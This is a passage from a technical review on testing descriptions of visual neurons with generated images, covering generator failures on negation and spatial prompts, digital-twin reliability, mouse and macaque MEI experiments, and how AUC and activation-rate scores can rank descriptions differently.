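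The photograph score is weak evidence, however. Correlations below 0.05 mean the descriptions predict very little of how the neurons respond across a whole dataset. The average also combines increases and decreases. With FLUX.1, the correlation fell from 0.081 to 0.065 for one ResNet-50 and rose from 0.057 to 0.066 for one ResNet-18. The swap also can't reveal a tendency that both generators share. If both generate a dog whenever the prompt asks for a curly coat, the scores will stay high.

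### Images unlike the generator's training data

Ji and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet-18 that classifies satellite images, which are unlike the images the generator learned from. The average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a ResNet-18 that classifies ordinary scenes. Two rival labelling methods also did worse on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect fell from 57% to 43%, and WWW from 47% to 37%. The generated images differed visibly from the satellite images in viewpoint and texture.

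The generator may not be the only cause. Unfamiliar images can also disrupt the matching of image crops to phrases, so some of the descriptions were probably worse to begin with. Ji and colleagues' average covers only the descriptions that passed their filter. The filter removes wrong descriptions but also correct ones that the generator can't draw, which may be partly why their average fell less than CLIP-Dissect's.

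The 75% rate is also surprisingly high given how different the images looked. The descriptions may capture textures that look similar from above and from the ground. But each neuron's threshold came from satellite images. Ground-level pictures are outside the network's normal range and might push a neuron above its threshold for unrelated reasons. Running generated images of unrelated things through the same network would show how often that happens.

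### What current generators can draw

Descriptions of visual neurons often do more than name an object. "Three dark dots" requires counting, and "a bright patch above a dark one" requires a spatial relation. "A red centre in a green ring" requires *attribute binding*, which means giving each part its own colour. "A smooth surface with no texture" requires negation.

On short, simple prompts, the best recent generators are fairly reliable at counting, position and attribute binding. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports results on GenEval, a standard benchmark of such prompts. Its own model scored 78% on counting, 85% on position and 71% on attribute binding, while Qwen-Image scored 89%, 76% and 77%. Older generators do much worse on position. FLUX.1, the generator that Zaigrajew and colleagues swapped in, scored 22%, so it would be a poor choice for testing a description that depends on where things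 are.

Even the newest models fail on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) used 801 prompts intended to be difficult, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. It tested image generators and also language models that write code to draw the picture. The table shows the percentage of scored images that met every hard requirement.

| Type of prompt | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
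|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 26.7 |
| Contrary to common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| All nine types | 23.9 | 14.9 | 40.5 |

Few neurons will need a description as demanding as the dice, but many tests need pictures that are contrary to common sense, because separating two features that normally occur together means drawing one without the other. Having a language model rewrite the prompts first raised GPT-Image-2.5's overall score from 14.9% to 33.0%, but its score on spatial prompts fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

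Image generators often fail to follow negation, even in very simple prompts. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The generators produced the named colour 85.0% of the time when the prompt asked for it, but avoided it only 31.3% of the time when the prompt ruled it out. In 41.5% of the failures across all the prompts, the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

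This could easily mislead someone testing a neuron. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the eye-like V4 neuron needs the highlight on the dark sphere, and asks for "a dark sphere with no highlight". If the generator draws the highlight anyway and the neuron responds, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the highlight doesn't matter. Asking for "a matt black ball" is safer. Rewording is harder when the description rules out a whole class of things, as "any texture except stripes" does. The researcher then has to test many specific alternatives.

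Spatial relations were unreliable even in prompts without negation. The eleven generators put two objects near or far from each other as requested in 45.8% of images, and one in front of or behind the other in 41.7%. These figures also count images with a missing object as failures. Scores were lower when prompts combined requirements. The best score was 76.3% for one positive requirement, 50.1% for two, and 8.4% for two positive and two negated ones. A paragraph-long feature hypothesis can easily contain four requirements.

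How much these failures matter depends on how the researcher scores the test. If a generator draws a feature correctly in only one image out of five, even a correct description will have an activation rate of only about 20%. Lad and colleagues instead kept the best of 15 images for each neuron. If each image succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of the 15 is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. But keeping the best image also makes it more likely that a description scores well by accident. If an unrequested feature that drives the unit appears in one image out of ten, a set of 15 will contain it 79% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because a generator that draws a phrase wrongly once will often do so every time, so extra images help less than these figures suggest.

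Researchers can still test a description when the generator often gets it wrong, as long as they can tell which images are correct. They can then generate more images and discard the incorrect ones. Testing is harder when the generator rarely draws the feature and no automatic check can recognise it. This is most likely with exact counts of many small elements, precise spatial layouts, and the angle and spacing of fine stripes.

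### Checking each image

Before anyone looks at the unit's responses, a vision-language model can check whether each test image shows what the description says. The order matters because a researcher who already knows the responses may find reasons to discard inconvenient images.

How well a vision-language model agrees with people about what an image shows depends heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight models with people on 600 generated images, scoring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 48 when it answered one question about the whole prompt and 74 when it answered a separate question about each object and requirement. Individual people scored 66 against the majority of the other annotators. Asking "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?" lowered the agreement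 of all eight models, by up to 19 points.

Counts and geometry are harder to check. Hu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark up the image first, for instance by drawing a box around every die. A program then counted the boxes. On 117 difficult questions, this raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%. The method takes about 60 model calls per image, so checking the roughly 17,000 test images in the macaque study would take about a million calls.

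Object detectors need less compute but go out of date, because the automatic judge stays the same while the image generators change. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "benchmark drift". In one of the examples in *EPIC* (2026), the original GenEval's detector counted two apples in an image that GPT-5.5 accepted as showing three. *SANEval* (Ramachandran and Yin, 2026) found that GenEval's scores had essentially no correlation with reference ratings on SANEval's images (−0.03). SANEval's own detector-based scorer did better, but only reached 0.22. However, the detector that Elfatairy and colleagues built agreed with people almost as well as Qwen3-VL-32B did. Anyone who uses an automatic check should first compare it with human judgements on a sample of their own images.

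Even a perfect check for the requested features would miss unrequested ones, such as the colour yellow when the prompt asked only for a cab. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which a vision-language model answers four yes/no questions about each image to detect visual styles that the prompt didn't request. The same approach would work for backgrounds or colours, but only those the researcher thinks to ask about. Comparing the test images that activate the unit with those that don't could suggest what to look for.

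### Other sources of test images

Using several generators reduces the influence of any one generator's style and lets the researcher match the generator to the description, since their strengths differ. In the tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, FLUX.2-dev was best on single positive requirements, with 76.3%, but scored only 42.6% on negated ones. Janus-Pro-7B scored about 55% on both and was the best of the eleven at negation. A description that passes with two generators is more credible than one that passes with only one, though generators trained on similar photographs may add the same details that the description didn't mention.

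*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of generator failures, describes methods that take a layout of boxes along with the text prompt, so the researcher can specify how many objects appear and where. The boxes make counts and positions more dependable, but someone has to turn the description into a layout, and a description like "several small dots" fits many layouts.

Researchers can avoid the generator by using natural photographs. They can search a large collection for images that match the description, leaving out the ones that suggested it, and check whether the unit responds to them. SigLIP's ratings in the LINE experiment use photographs similarly. If a description succeeds on generated images but fails on matching photographs, it probably succeeded because of something the generator added. But photographs bring back the problem of features that occur together, and rare combinations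 may have no matches. The search also depends on a model that matches text to images, and Elfatairy and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP-type models did little better than chance on captions containing negation.

For low-level features, the best test images come from a formula. A short program can draw a *grating*, a pattern of regular stripes, with an exact angle, spacing, contrast and phase. Gratings at every angle would test the orientation given in a V1 neuron's description, which the rotated images in the macaque study could not do.

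Such *parametric stimuli* also work well for testing counts and simple arrangements, and the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that language models could write many of the programs that draw them. But the researcher has to know which properties to vary, and a clean geometric pattern lacks the shading and texture of a photograph. Writing a program that draws a glossy, eye-like form set in skin-like tissue is much harder than writing one that places three black discs on a grey background.

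## Whether the predictive model is right about generated images

Even if every test image matches the description, the researcher needs to know how the unit responds to each one. For neurons in an animal, a digital twin usually predicts these responses. In the macaque study by Lad and colleagues, for example, all responses to generated images were predictions. Because a twin learns from photographs, it may predict responses to photographs well but be wrong about generated images.

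### What the accuracy score measures

Lad and colleagues used the twins that Karantzas and colleagues had fitted to 19,200 photographs from ImageNet. Karantzas and colleagues used another 4,800 to check progress during the fitting and 75 more for the final test. The monkeys saw each test photograph 20 to 50 times in a session and each of the others no more than once.

A neuron's spike count varies even when the same picture is shown again. For V1, the researchers therefore fitted the twins with a *Poisson loss*, which treats each spike count as a random draw around an expected value. If the twin predicts *m* spikes and the neuron fires *n*, the loss is *m* − *n* log *m*, which is smallest when *m* equals *n*. Fitting means adjusting the model in small steps to make the total loss over all the photographs as small as possible.

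The researchers scored each twin against the neuron's average response to each test photograph, because averaging removes most of the random variation. A twin at the cut-off correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in these averages. The rest comes from leftover noise and the twin's mistakes.

That matters most for extreme predictions. If predicted and true responses both follow a bell curve, then half the photographs that a twin at the cut-off places at the 95th percentile would have true responses below about the 74th. For a twin with a correlation of 0.8, the median would be about the 91st percentile. This regression to the mean happens even with familiar photographs. The numbers are rough, because real responses are lopsided and leftover noise makes a twin look less accurate than it is. But the same predicted percentile is probably much weaker evidence of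 a strong response for some neurons than for others.

Karantzas and colleagues checked whether the twins reproduce the general shape of the response distributions. The skewness of predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. The test photograph that a twin ranked highest usually drew one of the neuron's strongest recorded responses. But there were only 75 test photographs, so the highest-ranked one is a much less extreme image than the highest-ranked of 1.2 million.

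A correlation is also unaffected by the overall scale of the predictions. A twin that predicted exactly double every response would still score 1. A twin that was right about photographs but predicted double the real responses to generated images would also score 1 if the test contained no generated images.

### Images of a new kind

In photographs, a glossy dark sphere with a highlight is usually an eye, surrounded by eyelids and often fur. A twin that relied on the fur could predict a neuron's responses to photographs almost as well as one that relied on the highlight. Their predictions would differ only for unusual images, such as a marble on a white cloth, which are the kind that a good test of the description needs.

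*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several twins of mouse V1, all fitted to the same recordings from freely moving mice. The twins differed only in the design of the network that processes the image. More accurate twins tended to have richer internal representations, closer to those that biologists have measured in mouse V1. But some twins that predicted the neurons about equally well differed substantially in what their internal units responded to and in how well the researchers could read other information out of them.

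More varied training images should help. In some of the V4 sessions, Karantzas and colleagues used computer-rendered scenes for half of the images. Each scene showed one of ten simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, covered in a randomly chosen texture and placed against another texture. This separates features that usually occur together in photographs. A direct test of generalisation would be to fit a twin on the photographs alone and score it on the rendered scenes.

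*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, by Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce, gives a more specific reason for concern by comparing how network units and neurons respond to images from two generators. DeePSim tends to produce swirling textures without clear objects, while BigGAN produces photorealistic objects. In image classifiers, the best DeePSim images activated units more strongly than the best BigGAN images in every layer, even the last, whose units represent kinds of object. Neurons in the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), the next stage after V4, responded about equally to the best images from each generator.

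A twin built on an image classifier could therefore underrate realistic images of objects for PIT neurons. V4 neurons preferred the textures, as the classifiers did, so this mismatch may not affect the macaque descriptions. Wang and Ponce tested the classifiers themselves, and fitting a readout to recorded neurons might correct some of the difference.

PIT neurons also changed their preference over time. They responded more to the texture images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more to the object images from 110 milliseconds on. The twins that Lad and colleagues used can't represent this change because they output only one number per image. For a PIT neuron, "curved brown texture" might be a better description of the early response and "bird" of the late one.

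### Images that exploit the model's mistakes

Optimised images carry an extra risk, because the optimisation favours any change that raises the predicted response, even when the prediction is wrong. For example, someone can change a picture of a dog too slightly for people to notice and still make an image classifier label it an ostrich. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. An MEI for a neuron could in principle be one, with a pattern that excites the twin but not the neuron in the animal.

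Researchers reduce the risk in several ways. They limit the contrast of an MEI and smooth it during the optimisation. They also average the predictions of several twins, since a quirk of one is unlikely to appear in all of them. The ResNet-50 inside the V4 twins had also gone through *adversarial training*, in which a network learns to classify deliberately altered pictures correctly. This makes the network less sensitive to small, meaningless changes.

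The twin's predictions should be more reliable for images made from a description than for MEIs, because the generator works from the text and has no access to the twin. But the spatial search in the macaque study, which kept the version of each image with the highest predicted response, is a mild form of optimisation. If the neuron responds about equally to all the versions, the search will select the one whose response the twin overestimates most. Choosing the version with one twin and scoring it with another would largely avoid this problem, provided the two twins have different errors.

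### Agreement without the neuron

Gemini, Imagen and the networks inside the twins all learned from broadly similar collections of photographs, and ImageNet supplied both the photographs the monkeys saw and the ones screened with the twins. These models may therefore share biases that the monkeys' neurons don't have.

Suppose a V4 neuron responds to any dark patch with a sharp, light border. The V4 twin's core is a fixed ResNet-50, so the readout can use only the features that ResNet-50 already has. ResNet-50 was trained on photographs, many of animals, so it may have good features for eyes and poor ones for dark patches in general. The readout then relies on the eye features, and the twin ranks photographs of eyes highest. Gemini describes a glossy dark sphere with a highlight, Imagen draws one, and the twin predicts a strong response. The description passes the test, even though the real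 neuron might respond just as strongly to an ink blot.

The random photographs in the macaque study seldom reached the 95th percentile, so the twin does not predict a strong response to almost everything, and the search alone does not explain the result.

But the same twin scores both the random photographs and the generated images. If it wrongly gives eyes high scores, a generated eye will score higher than a random photograph of a bridge, just as it would if the twin were right. The comparison also doesn't control for style, because the random images are photographs. A twin might give too high a score to images with the clean backgrounds and smooth surfaces typical of generated images, whatever they show. A comparison with images generated from random prompts would reveal this error, but not the bias towards eyes.

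Karantzas and colleagues partly address this problem by checking one model's predictions against another's. They took the photographs and optimised images that the original twins predicted would most excite or suppress each neuron. A second model, the *evaluator*, then predicted each neuron's response to these images, and they ranked those predictions among the evaluator's predictions for 200,000 other images. In both V1 and V4, the exciting images consistently ranked near the top and the suppressing images near the bottom.

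The V4 evaluator had a completely different design and learned its visual features from the neural recordings alone, without first learning to classify photographs. So a preference for eyes that came only from ResNet-50 would probably have disappeared. The V1 evaluator had the same design as the original twin and learned from the same recordings, but started from different weights. Agreement between it and the twin mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on chance details of training.

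Even the V4 models learned from the same neurons' responses to the same pictures. If those responses fit a preference for eyes and a preference for the fur around them equally well, two very different models can make the same wrong prediction. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that the agreement reflects "true neuronal selectivity", but agreement between models can't establish that by itself. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend heavily on predictions and cite earlier experiments in living animals as support.

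Researchers could use the same check on descriptions. An evaluator could quickly process the roughly 17,000 images from the macaque study, and a description that passed with one twin and failed with the other would be worth re-examining.

### Showing optimised images to mice

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) reported the first of those experiments in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They warned that a neural network may not work well on images unlike its training data, so an MEI might not drive the real neuron. Their method for testing this, the *inception loop*, is to record from neurons, fit a model, synthesise images with it, and show the images to the same neurons.

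The researchers recorded from more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice, using a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal of the neurons' activity. On the first day, the mice saw 5,000 different photographs, plus 100 more that appeared ten times each. The researchers then fitted the model and made MEIs for 150 neurons per mouse, all with responses that were reliable and reasonably easy to predict. Over the following days, they showed the mice the MEIs and several kinds of comparison image.

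Many of the MEIs had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, and looked quite different from the striped Gabor patches that textbooks describe. The table shows how many neurons responded more to their MEI than to each comparison image. The last three rows come from one mouse.

| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the comparison |
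|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a simpler, linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match the MEI | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The result for Gabor patches is the most striking, because it contradicts the standard account of what V1 neurons prefer, at least in mice. The cropped photographs were a harder comparison, because Walker and colleagues had used the same model to select them from 5,000 new photographs, and they often looked very much like the MEIs. The MEIs still evoked stronger responses in about three-quarters of the neurons.

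Eleven neurons responded significantly more to the photograph. If the two images had been equally effective for all 150 neurons, about four would have shown such a difference by chance. So the model was probably wrong about the best image for at least a few neurons, even among those whose responses it predicted reasonably well.

Walker and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.68 between the predicted and measured responses to the MEIs, which is good evidence that the model generalised to synthetic images. However, the MEIs tested the model near the top of each neuron's range, and a description can pass with images that produce much weaker responses. On average, only 1.6% of photographs had a predicted response more than half as strong as the MEI's. For a typical neuron in that group, an image at the 95th percentile would therefore produce less than half the response to the MEI.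 Many macaque neurons respond to a wider range of images, so the gap may be smaller for them.

### Testing the model in macaque V4

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues also tested optimised images in macaque V4, using recordings that combined the activity of several neurons. Willeke and colleagues later did this for single neurons in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. They recorded from more than 1,200 V4 neurons over 100 sessions with two monkeys, and built twins on the same kind of adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Karantzas and colleagues used. The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' average responses. Many of the MEIs showed textures, curves or grids, and some looked like eyes.

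To test the MEIs, the researchers had to fit the twins and synthesise the images within a day, before they lost track of the neurons. In each session, they picked the six neurons whose responses the twin predicted best. They showed each neuron's MEI 20 times, along with the seven best crops from 5,000 new photographs, matched to the MEI in size, position and contrast. They then used the shape of the spikes and the responses to repeated photographs to check that they were still recording from the same neurons.

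This left 55 neurons from one monkey. On average, the neurons responded more to their own MEI than to the best photographs, and much more than to other neurons' MEIs. The twins were as accurate for the set of MEIs and cropped photographs as for ordinary photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 for each. Since that set mixed synthetic images with photographs, a twin that greatly overestimated responses to MEIs would probably have scored lower on it.

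These neurons were the easiest to predict, though. Their average correlation on photographs was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for all the neurons. The experiment therefore can't show whether a twin just above a cut-off of 0.4 is equally reliable with synthetic images.

In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer noted how few neurons were in the test and asked how the modest accuracy of 0.43 affected the results. That reviewer also complained that the paper didn't discuss adversarial images. Both reviewers objected that the researchers had tried only ResNet-50, so the MEIs might reflect the network or its training images as well as the neurons.

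The reviewers were especially sceptical of the claim that V4 neurons fall into groups resembling those in artificial networks. Since the twins contain an artificial network, some resemblance might be built in. One reviewer asked whether ResNet was "just re-stating what it already knows", and suggested comparing the groups with those in the network before it was fitted to V4.

The recordings partly address this criticism. An MEI that reflected only ResNet-50's biases wouldn't reliably drive a neuron more strongly than the best photographs do. But many different images might drive a neuron well, and the network may influence which of them the optimisation finds. One network could produce an eye-like MEI where another would produce an equally effective image that looks nothing like an eye. Someone who describes only the first image will conclude that the neuron responds to eyes.

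All these experiments tested images that were predicted to excite a neuron. Karantzas and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tested in living animals whether the images that a twin predicts will suppress a neuron do suppress it, so the suppressive descriptions in the macaque study have less experimental support than the excitatory ones.

### Many images for one neuron

A single MEI can't show which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. Ding and colleagues therefore synthesised 20 images, which they call *varied exciting inputs*, for each neuron in mouse V1. They made the images as different from one another as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at or above 85% of the response to the MEI.

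They tested these images on 500 neurons in eight mice. The average measured response was 75% of the response to the MEI, whereas the model predicted 85%. The difference is small but statistically clear. One would expect it if the optimisation had exploited some of the model's errors, because pushing the images as far apart as the model allowed would favour images whose responses the model overestimated.

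In a more detailed test on 149 neurons, Ding and colleagues showed ten of the images 20 times each. Only 18.4% of the images produced a response significantly below 85% of the MEI's. With so few repeats, many real shortfalls wouldn't be significant, so the other 81.6% may include many images that also fell short. The researchers' own calculation suggests that the typical response was between 64% and 73% of the MEI's.

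Even 64% is a strong response for these neurons. When the researchers screened 41 million crops of natural images, the model predicted a response that strong for only 0.17%. The model therefore overestimated the responses but correctly predicted that the images would be exceptional. An error of this size would hardly affect the percentile score of an image near the top of the range, but it could easily change the result for an image that only just reached the 95th percentile.

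These percentages are all relative to the measured response to the MEI. If the model exaggerated its predictions for the MEI and the varied images by the same factor, the ratio would stay the same. The exaggeration wouldn't be visible in correlations either. To detect it, researchers would have to compare predicted and measured response sizes directly, which is difficult when a neuron's overall firing rate drifts. Willeke and colleagues saw this drift in some of their V4 neurons.

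The varied images also led to a new account of some of the neurons. These neurons respond to a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field and to a particular texture in the rest, regardless of which piece of the texture appears there. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*. A single MEI would have shown only one piece of the texture, so it couldn't have revealed that other pieces work just as well.

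### Letting the neuron steer the generator

A researcher can also guide the generator with the neuron's measured responses instead of a predictive model. Wang and Ponce did this with macaque neurons in V1, V4 and PIT. The generators DeePSim and BigGAN turn a list of numbers (4,096 for DeePSim and 256 for BigGAN) into a picture, and a slight change to the numbers changes the picture slightly.

In each session, Wang and Ponce chose one recording site, which could pick up a single neuron or a small group, and showed the monkey a batch of 25 to 40 images from each generator, each for a tenth of a second. A search program then compared the firing rates and produced a new batch from numbers close to those whose images had drawn the highest rates. They repeated this for at least 15 batches, mixing the two generators' images together throughout. They counted a run as a success if the firing rate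 in two consecutive batches was significantly higher than in the first two.

| Area | Runs per generator | Successful with DeePSim (textures) | Successful with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

The responses here are measurements, so errors in a twin can't affect them. But the generator still limits what the search can find. Searches with BigGAN failed at every V1 site, and V4 sites where the search succeeded with both generators still ended up responding more to the textures. When Wang and Ponce used each generator to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim was much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

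The two generators often produced very different pictures for the same site. For one PIT site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. The surface and the bird's neck had a similar curved edge. For another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

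Wang and Ponce think most sites respond to local features like these and not to whole objects. Alternatively, a site might respond to several unrelated things. To distinguish these possibilities, they mapped which parts of the images best explained the responses and compared the maps from the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for maps from the same site and close to zero for maps from different sites. The difference is highly significant, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, so many sites may still respond to several unrelated things.

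### From a confirmed image to a tested description

When a neuron responds strongly to its MEI, the predictive model has made a correct prediction. The test didn't involve a description, so someone who then looks at the MEI and calls it "eye-like" is making a new claim. The recorded response can't confirm that claim, because the neuron would have responded the same way whatever anyone called the image.

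A researcher who had used only BigGAN would have seen a bird and a strong measured response, and might well have written "birds". One who had used only DeePSim might have written "curved brown surfaces". Both images drive the site, but each suggests a description that doesn't fit the other. Wang told John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

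A description gets a real test only when someone uses it to make new images or other new stimuli and measures the response. Antonello and colleagues did this for language with generative causal testing, and 41 of 51 voxels responded more to the paragraph generated from their own explanation than to the others. If the comparison was with the average of the other paragraphs, worthless explanations would have produced this result in about half of the voxels (25 or 26), and 41 would be very unlikely.

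That experiment tested the words themselves, which none of the MEI experiments did. But a voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so a broad topic such as food preparation may describe its responses better than it would describe a single cell's. Language models are also good at writing a paragraph about a given topic, while image generators still have trouble with angles and spatial relations. The method may therefore not work as well with descriptions of V4 neurons as it did with text.

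Varun Wadia and colleagues tested an explicit account of single human neurons in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*. As Neuroscience News reports in *How the Brain Replays Sight to Create Mental Images*, they recorded 714 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which handles object recognition. The 16 participants had epilepsy and had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Of the neurons recorded, 456 responded selectively to at least one of five categories, including faces and plants.

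The researchers used an image-classifying network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space of visual features. For 367 of the 456 neurons, the response depended on how far the picture lay along a particular direction in that space. This relationship, called an *axis code*, can be written as *r* = *a* · *x* + *b*, where *r* is the neuron's response, *x* is the picture's list of numbers, *a* is the neuron's preferred direction and *b* is a constant. The formula predicts a response for any picture. The team used the code to generate new images and, according to Wadia, correctly predicted how the brain would respond to them.

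This supports the formula, but the formula's direction is a long list of weights on a network's features, not a description in words. Someone could look at pictures from the two ends of the axis and summarise the difference as "round and smooth against thin and spiky", but that phrase would need to be tested separately, and the images from the code can't do that, for the same reason that an MEI can't.

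Testing the macaque descriptions against recorded responses would be practical. Willeke and colleagues recorded 17 neurons together in one session. Showing 15 test images per neuron, 20 times each, would take 5,100 presentations. Karantzas and colleagues showed 15 images per trial and ran up to 1,400 trials in a day, so at 15 images per trial the test would need only 340 trials. That leaves time to show the photographs for fitting the twins first, although the descriptions and test images would then have to be ready within hours.

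Every neuron would be tested with the images made for all the others. These would be demanding controls, because neurons recorded on the same probe often have similar preferences. When Willeke and colleagues showed people nine MEIs from one session beside nine from a mixture of sessions, the participants picked the single-session set as more consistent for 73% of sessions. If the images made from a neuron's description made it respond more than those made from its neighbours' descriptions, the description would therefore have to capture something fairly specific about that neuron.

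## How responses are scored and against what baseline

To judge a description, a researcher has to reduce the unit's responses to a score and compare that score with a baseline. Two common scores can rank the same pair of descriptions in opposite orders, so the choice of score matters. The baseline matters at least as much, because with enough tries even unrelated images will produce a strong response.

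### Four scores on the same responses

Take an invented example. An artificial neuron responds to ten control photographs with activations of 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 16. A researcher then tests three descriptions of it, with five generated images each. Four scores are in common use:

- The percentile of an image is 100 × (photographs with a weaker response) ÷ (all photographs).
- The activation rate is (test images with a response above *T*) ÷ (all test images), where *T* is the threshold. Ten photographs are too few for a top-1% threshold, so the example uses *T* = 8, which one of them exceeds.
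- The AUC is (pairs in which the test image has the stronger response) ÷ (all pairs), where each pair consists of one test image and one control image.
- The mean activation difference is (mean test response − mean control response) ÷ *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the control responses. Here the control mean is 6. The squared differences from it add up to 144, so *s* = √(144 ÷ 9) = 4.

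For description A, the test images produce responses of 3, 10, 12, 14 and 21. The first is higher than the responses to two of the photographs, the next three are each higher than nine, and the last is higher than all ten. The test image therefore has the higher response in 39 of 50 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. The mean response is 12, so the mean activation difference is (12 − 6) ÷ 4 = 1.5.

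| Description | Test responses | Percentile of best image | Percentile of median image | Activation rate | AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 10, 12, 14, 21 | 100 | 90 | 80% | 0.78 | 1.5 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 80 | 80 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| C | 3, 3, 5, 5, 44 | 100 | 40 | 20% | 0.44 | 1.5 |

Description B has the highest AUC, although none of its images drives the neuron strongly. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 would raise its activation rate from 0% to 100%. Description C ties with A on two scores because of a single response of 44. Its other four images draw weaker responses than the average photograph, which shows up only in the AUC, the activation rate and the median.

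If the same photographs serve as controls and as the reference collection, the AUC is the average percentile of the test images divided by 100. Description A's images are at the 20th, 90th, 90th, 90th and 100th percentiles, which average 78, so its AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, the test images outrank 95% of the photographs. It is much easier to get one image out of many to the 95th percentile than to reach that average.

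An AUC can't go above 1, so it stops distinguishing between descriptions once every test image activates the neuron more than every control does. The mean activation difference has no such ceiling but is sensitive to outliers, as description C shows, so Kopf and colleagues report both. Their AUC formula counts a tie against the test image. If a neuron outputs exactly zero for most images, even a random description could score well below 0.5. Counting each tie as half a win avoids this problem.

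Some papers, including *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), also report the average response to the test images without subtracting a control average. This is enough to rank two descriptions of one unit, but a unit that responds strongly to everything will have a high average for every description. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) therefore reports an AUC as well as its normalised average.

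All these scores measure how a unit responds when an image matches the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also defines a score in the other direction. It takes the images that activate a neuron and calculates the share that contain the described concept, which is one way to measure coverage.

### Testing the score on known labels

Before using these scores on neurons whose function was unknown, Kopf and colleagues tested them on 50 output neurons in each of the four classifiers they had used to compare generated images with photographs. For each neuron, they scored 50 generated images of its own class against ImageNet's validation photographs, which the networks had not trained on. They then repeated this with images generated from randomly chosen class names.

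| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | Mean activation difference, true label | Mean activation difference, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

On average, the scores separate true labels from random ones almost perfectly. When the researchers regenerated the images for six classes from ten different random starting points, the average AUC of 0.998 hardly changed.

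The AUCs for random labels varied widely across neurons, though, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about one wrong label in seven would score above 0.7, and one in fifteen above 0.8. With 50 images drawn independently, the standard deviation would be only about 0.04. The real spread is larger because the 50 images for a label all show the same thing. If a neuron for one breed of dog also responds somewhat to other dogs, all 50 images of the wrong breed will produce higher responses.

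Many of these wrong labels would be significant under a standard test, because it treats the images as independent. An AUC of 0.75 for a single neuron is therefore weak evidence for a description, however many images the researcher generates. An average of 0.75 over 50 neurons would be good evidence that a labelling method does better than chance.

Some of the control photographs for each neuron showed the neuron's own class. When Kopf and colleagues repeated the test without them, random labels scored higher than before, between 0.49 and 0.52. Removing the photographs can't explain that rise, because each class makes up only 0.1% of the total. The researchers had probably drawn different random labels. But the removal did raise the mean activation difference for true labels, from 13.1 to 14.7 on ViT-B/16, because a few very strong responses among the controls had inflated the standard deviation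 and so lowered the score.

This was an easy test of the scores, since most random class names are unrelated to the right one. A harder test would use near misses, such as "teacup" for the "coffee mug" neuron. If both labels scored 0.98, the score would do little to help choose between the descriptions that labelling methods actually produce.

### Ranking methods on hidden neurons

Kopf and colleagues next compared three labelling methods on 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. MILAN writes a phrase for each neuron, using a model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a neuron's most activating images to a word from a long list. INVERT searches the labels in an annotated dataset for the one whose photographs the neuron best separates from the rest, measured by AUC. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the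 mean activation difference.

| Network and training photographs | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
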